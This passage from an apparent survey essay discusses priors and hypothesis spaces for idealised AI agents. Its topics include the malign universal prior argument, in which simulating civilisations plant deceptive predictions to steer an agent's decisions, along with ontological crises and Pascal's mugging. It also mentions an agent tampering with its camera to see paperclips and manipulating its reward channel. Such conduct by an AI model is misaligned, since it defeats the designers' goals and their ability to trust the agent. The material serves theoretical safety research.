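For example, an agent might find a lever that, on nearly every account of the world, wrecks a machine worth 100 units when pulled. On one strange account, pulling it produces goods worth a million. If the strange account deserves a prior of one in a million, the expected gain from pulling is 1 unit and the expected loss is about 100, so the agent should leave the lever alone. If the designers mistakenly set the prior at one in a thousand, the expected gain rises to 1,000 units, and the agent pulls the lever and wrecks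 the machine. The agent will lower its credence in the strange account after seeing the wreckage, but it could not have done so if the lever had wrecked the agent itself.

Leaving hypotheses out can be just as dangerous here. AIXI might drop the anvil because none of its hypotheses describes what would happen next. When an action is irreversible, the mistakes caused by too wide or too narrow a hypothesis space can both be permanent, and a designer has to compare how likely and how harmful each would be. The third step of glomerulus's argument is no longer enough to decide between a wide space and a narrow one.

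### The case for a narrower space

Bensinger accepted more of the zero-prior argument than his conclusion might suggest. He wrote that an AI with reasonable priors and bridge rules would presumably demote silly ideas by itself, so there is no separate reason to exclude them. He worried that people might not be able to supply reasonable priors, or to check them before anyone relied on the system.

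A wider hypothesis space is harder to check if people must set the prior of each strange hypothesis by hand. If each prior has an independent 1% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad prior is about 10% with ten hypotheses and above 99.99% with a thousand. A uniform rule avoids this problem because people can study the rule instead of the individual hypotheses. Bensinger's example of such a rule was Kolmogorov complexity, but it covers only computable hypotheses. He thought that before extending it, researchers would have to estimate how likely an AI is to meet uncomputable situations, how badly an AI that can't represent them would do, and whether some broader rule is still simple enough to check.

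He also expected researchers to have limited time, so they should prefer extensions that would change the AI's decisions and that they couldn't safely leave to the first AI to work out. By this standard, the case for including idealism is weak if it makes the same predictions as physics and the agent's goals don't concern who has experiences. The case is much stronger if the goals do concern who has experiences, as with the ring's owner.

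Strange hypotheses may also be penalized too little for complexity. A hypothesis that no program expresses has no program length, so somebody has to choose its penalty in another way. Bensinger worried about this in the case of the irreducible witch. glomerulus replied that evidence corrects a slightly high prior. That is right about a witch who makes testable predictions, but it doesn't help with a witch who causes exactly what physics predicts, or one who threatens to act only after the agent has made an irreversible choice.

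Bensinger also argued that an agent can predict what people believe about a doctrine it cannot itself entertain, because human brains are computable. An agent with no hypothesis about monads could still predict that Leibniz would defend them. It could also respect the wishes of people who believe in them. But it would have no probability of its own for the existence of monads. If philosophers found a decisive argument for monads, the agent would correctly predict that they would be persuaded, but it could not come to believe in monads itself.

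Kokotajlo replied that designers would probably want an AI to reason as they wish they reasoned themselves. In the same thread, an anonymous commenter described how a designer could favour physicalism without assuming outright that there is a single fundamental reality. The designer could give higher priors to sets of theories with fewer fundamental levels and leave the rest possible. This keeps the agent correctable, and the preference for fewer levels is a single rule that people can examine. A catch-all hypothesis is another compromise. It reserves some probability for missing theories without requiring anyone to formalise them, but it gives the agent no predictions to act on.

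A narrow space might also seem safer because an agent can't plan around something it can't imagine. The commenter Adele_L suggested that an agent with no concept of itself as part of the world might destroy itself if it became too ambitious, which would act as a safeguard. Bensinger expected such an agent to be too limited to be useful and to make mistakes that are hard to anticipate. For example, an agent that wanted paperclips might tamper with its camera so that it saw paperclips everywhere, believing that this would change the world.

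### Worlds whose inhabitants shape the predictions

The universal prior is the widest prior that most of this literature considers. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that it may be "malign", because some of its weight goes to worlds whose inhabitants would deliberately influence its predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might come to rely on those predictions. They give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask for the next ones, which will come from a person who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. They can then use the prediction instead of waiting a year for the person's answer.

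In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu explains why the shortest program for such a sequence might produce it indirectly. He imagines a version of Python in which every character of code must appear ten times in a row, except inside quoted text. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add one command that runs it. Similarly, the shortest program in the universal prior that predicts a person might be one that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate that person.

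The argument begins with the universal prior, which penalises a program for its length but not for its running time. A short program can therefore run a whole universe for billions of years. Some simple universes will produce intelligent beings, who may work out that a short program could be reading its output from a particular part of their world. They could search for other worlds where people use the universal prior to make important decisions. In the part the program would read, they could then write everything those people have observed so far, followed by a false continuation that leads to the decision the beings want.

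Until the decision, the inhabitants' program predicts as well as the correct physics, so evidence does not reduce its share of the weight. Which program has more weight therefore depends on their lengths. A program for the correct physics must specify the laws and then pick out one sensor in an enormous universe. The inhabitants' program must specify a different universe and where to read its output, but it doesn't need to specify the sensor's location because the inhabitants find the sensor themselves.

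Xu estimates that a suitable universe could take about 16 bytes to specify. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule takes about 4 to 6 bytes in the most convenient language, the starting pattern 8, and the instruction for reading the output up to 2. His range for the total is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The inhabitants can also concentrate on worlds whose reference machine makes their own universe simple, and on the one decision in a thousand that is important. He estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use such a machine. Concentrating in both ways multiplies the inhabitants' weight by 10⁹ to 10¹², which is equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits.

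Xu presents these figures as rough guesses, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. The manipulators' prediction gets about 99.9% of the two programs' combined weight if their program is ten bits shorter than the one for correct physics, but it gets only about 0.1% if their program is ten bits longer. Nobody has calculated either length even to within a thousand bits.

Commenters pointed out in a later discussion of the argument that a bound on total prediction error does not remove the risk. An agent that can lose at most 100 bits over an infinite future could still give the truth a probability of one in a million on the day of the crucial decision, because it would lose only 20 bits by doing so. The inhabitants choose when their hypothesis fails, and they would wait until a mistake would be disastrous for the agent, whereas an ordinary false hypothesis fails at times unrelated to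 what the agent is deciding.

### Objections to the malign-prior argument

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu replies that the switch needs no extra code, because the inhabitants' decision to deceive follows from the laws of their universe.

Civilisations that try to influence a prediction in different directions would not necessarily cancel one another out. A hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple universe might dominate all the others. Even a hundred equally powerful civilisations could avoid cancelling out if each tried to intervene with a probability of 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the influence on average.

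The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a more technical objection in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). People in a computable universe would have influence over the universal prior, but they can neither calculate its predictions nor simulate anybody who uses it, because it is uncomputable. They could simulate somebody who uses a practical approximation, but that approximation would favour programs that run quickly. A program that has to run a whole universe before it prints anything is extremely slow, so they would have little influence over the approximation.

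A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require such complete knowledge. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess how officials will judge the advice and exploit this without building a copy of the government. In nostalgebraist's view, the whole argument depends on whether this kind of partial knowledge would be enough, which earlier accounts had not addressed. The objection seems serious to me. It leaves the argument possible, but much less certain than its step-by-step presentation suggests.

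Designers could also change the prior. A prior that penalises running time would give less weight to slow universes, although it might still favour a universe whose inhabitants think very quickly. Designers could instead use precise historical data to choose the reference machine, so that outsiders would have to simulate that history to learn which prior to influence. Xu notes that this works only if simulating history takes a lot of computation and the manipulators can't coordinate across worlds.

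Another suggestion, so far only a sketch, is to put the prior on a person's beliefs instead of on programs. When an AI talks with a user, it would consider different sets of probabilities that the user might assign to statements, such as 90% for "I will repeat a phrase if somebody asks me to". A few rules would be fixed, and others would favor beliefs that are logically consistent and change slowly. The designer would limit how much information each set of beliefs contains, rather than the length of a program that generates it. The AI would not need to run any universes, so there would be no inhabitants who could interfere. But if the designer adds rules of inference and prefers simple ones, the prior starts to resemble a prior over programs again. It would also describe the user's beliefs, which an agent could know perfectly without learning what the world is made of.

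### Versions that don't need the universal prior

David Matolcsi makes the argument without the universal prior in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). In his story, humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether to fight some aliens or accept their territorial demands. The oracle must give the probability that the president will approve of each choice ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, humanity should fight. But the oracle reasons that for each real decision of this kind, there may be a million easily run simulations of an oracle facing the same choice. It advises surrender because it concludes that it is almost certainly in a simulation, that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens', and that the simulators will show it a disappointed president if it recommends war.

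No evidence could have corrected the oracle in time, because the simulators would intervene only after it answered. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability without considering how much each case matters. Suppose the real decision matters a billion times as much as each simulated one. A million simulations together would then matter a thousandth as much as the real decision. An adviser who weighted the cases by importance would act as though the decision were real, even while believing that it probably wasn't.

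Cole Wyeth had doubted that the original argument described an attack, because he thought that if a good reasoner would take the possibility of manipulative simulators seriously, people should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says he came to see a flaw in the universal prior that might give the simulators an unfair advantage. The prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor runs on a computer. Under the prior, the predictor's observations could come from the inside of a star, so a program for correct physics needs extra bits to specify a robot or a brain. A program containing simulators who care only about decision-makers avoids most of those bits, because the simulators supply that information.

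Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai between the real world and a simulation run in another world with the same laws. A program for the real world contains the laws, the world's starting conditions and a pointer to the agent. A program for a simulation contains the same laws, the starting conditions of the simulators' world and a pointer to one simulation. If the simulation program is 40 bits longer than the real-world program but the simulators run a trillion copies, the copies together have about as much weight as the real world.

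The simulators still face many obstacles. Their universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide enormous computing power, and its inhabitants have to care a lot about influencing other universes. Wyeth also expects the agent to worry less the longer it goes without an intervention. Decisive moments have short descriptions, and there are only about two million descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so such moments must eventually become rare. But in the passage Wyeth quotes, Dai had already suggested that simulators could maintain their total weight by abandoning each simulation after intervening and starting a new one from the agent's real, undisturbed history. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

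A review published beneath Xu's post concludes, more worryingly, that any sufficiently powerful agent is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, as AIXI's do. It argues that penalising slow programs would not be a reliable defence and recommends abandoning these Cartesian hypotheses. On this view, the danger comes from how the hypotheses represent the agent, so a designer could address it without reducing the number of ontologies the agent can consider.

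### Goals that depend on an ontology

A wide hypothesis space also causes problems for an agent's goals. A goal defined in one ontology may have no meaning once the agent adopts another. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what the goal now requires.

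The same thing could happen in the ring. An agent that believes in Particle might aim to keep a specific particle away from cell three. If it comes to believe in Flashes, it could try to keep cell three dark, but it would no longer believe there is a particle to keep away. Its new beliefs don't determine whether its designers wanted the cell kept dark.

AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal is to receive rewards through a fixed channel, whatever the world consists of. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world and the agent may learn to manipulate the channel. He proposes translating the goal instead, using a method for models with finitely many hidden states, in which each action changes the state and each state produces an observation. He looks for a map φ that gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. If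 U measures how good each old state is, the value of a new state is the average of U over the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

A good map should let each model stand in for the other. The agent could take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

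T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ · T₀ · φ

Here T₀ and T₁ are tables of how an action changes the state in the old and new models, and φ⁻¹ maps in the opposite direction to φ but need not be its exact inverse. The two models should also agree about observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

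He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search gives the first three columns below. The last column applies the same map to an agent that wanted to stand on the second square.

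| New square | Old square, with probability | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved, as most people would expect. In the other case, the agent gets about half credit for standing in the middle. That may be reasonable if the designer wanted it to be near the left end, but not if the designer chose the goal because there was a power socket on the second square. The map reflects the structure of the two corridors but not the reason for choosing the goal.

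De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it doesn't cover continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. His search also found several imperfect solutions before the best one.

De Blanc's method has a further difficulty with rival accounts of what things are made of. It requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anybody labels their states, and Dreamer and Particle have the same structure. Suppose an agent that believes in Dreamer wants to spare the mind distress, and the mind is distressed whenever it imagines cell three. If the agent switches to Particle, the map will translate this goal perfectly into keeping the particle out of cell three, even though the goal was meant to protect a mind that Particle doesn't include.

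De Blanc imagines a programmer who states a goal in one ontology and uses a procedure to translate it into all the others before turning the agent on. With a thousand ontologies, people would have to check 999 translations as well as the priors. A fixed ontology avoids this work, but de Blanc doesn't think an agent with one could be very powerful.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

An agent that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A hypothesis with a tiny probability but large enough stakes can therefore determine what the agent does. People often call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens an absurdly large harm.

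The universal prior gives little protection, because short programs can describe very large numbers. At eight bits per character, changing "10 to the power of 10 lives" to "10 to the power of 100 lives" takes one more character, which divides the hypothesis's weight by 256 and multiplies its stakes by 10⁹⁰. If the whole threat adds 100 bits to a program for ordinary physics, its relative weight is about 10⁻³⁰, but the expected loss is still about 10⁷⁰ lives. An action certain to save a million lives would be negligible by comparison. Larger threats would matter even more, and if value is unbounded, the expected value may be undefined.

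Threats in opposite directions would not reliably cancel out either. If one demon rewards the agent for an action and another punishes it equally, the demon whose program is one bit shorter gets twice the prior weight, and this determines the agent's choice. The agent's decisions would then depend on the part of the prior that people are least able to check. This makes Bensinger's worry about vetting more serious, because an error of one part in 10³⁰ in the prior could affect the agent's decisions more than everything it has observed.

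In the comments under Wyeth's post, one participant suggested that a better decision theory could solve the problem, because simulators would have no reason to simulate an agent that would never give in to them. Another replied that the agent needs a prior before it can reason about simulators at all, and that nothing marks a manipulated belief as manipulated. The agent's model of the world simply starts predicting that most of its available actions will lead to a vast loss.

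Limiting how much outcomes can differ in value is a more direct remedy. If any two outcomes differ by at most the equivalent of 10¹² lives, a hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can change an action's expected value by at most 10⁻¹⁸ lives. But beyond some point the agent becomes indifferent to further lives, even when they are certain to be real.

A designer could instead tell the agent to ignore hypotheses below some probability when it acts, but to keep updating them. Unlike a zero prior, this lets the agent be corrected, since enough evidence would lift a true hypothesis above the threshold. But the result depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. With a threshold of one in a trillion, an agent would ignore a 1% risk split into a trillion equally likely variants, unless it first added their probabilities together. A threshold also wouldn't have helped Matolcsi's oracle,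 because it thought it was almost certainly in a simulation. Matolcsi wanted such an adviser to give more weight to improbable cases with high stakes, but this also makes an agent vulnerable to the stranger's threat.
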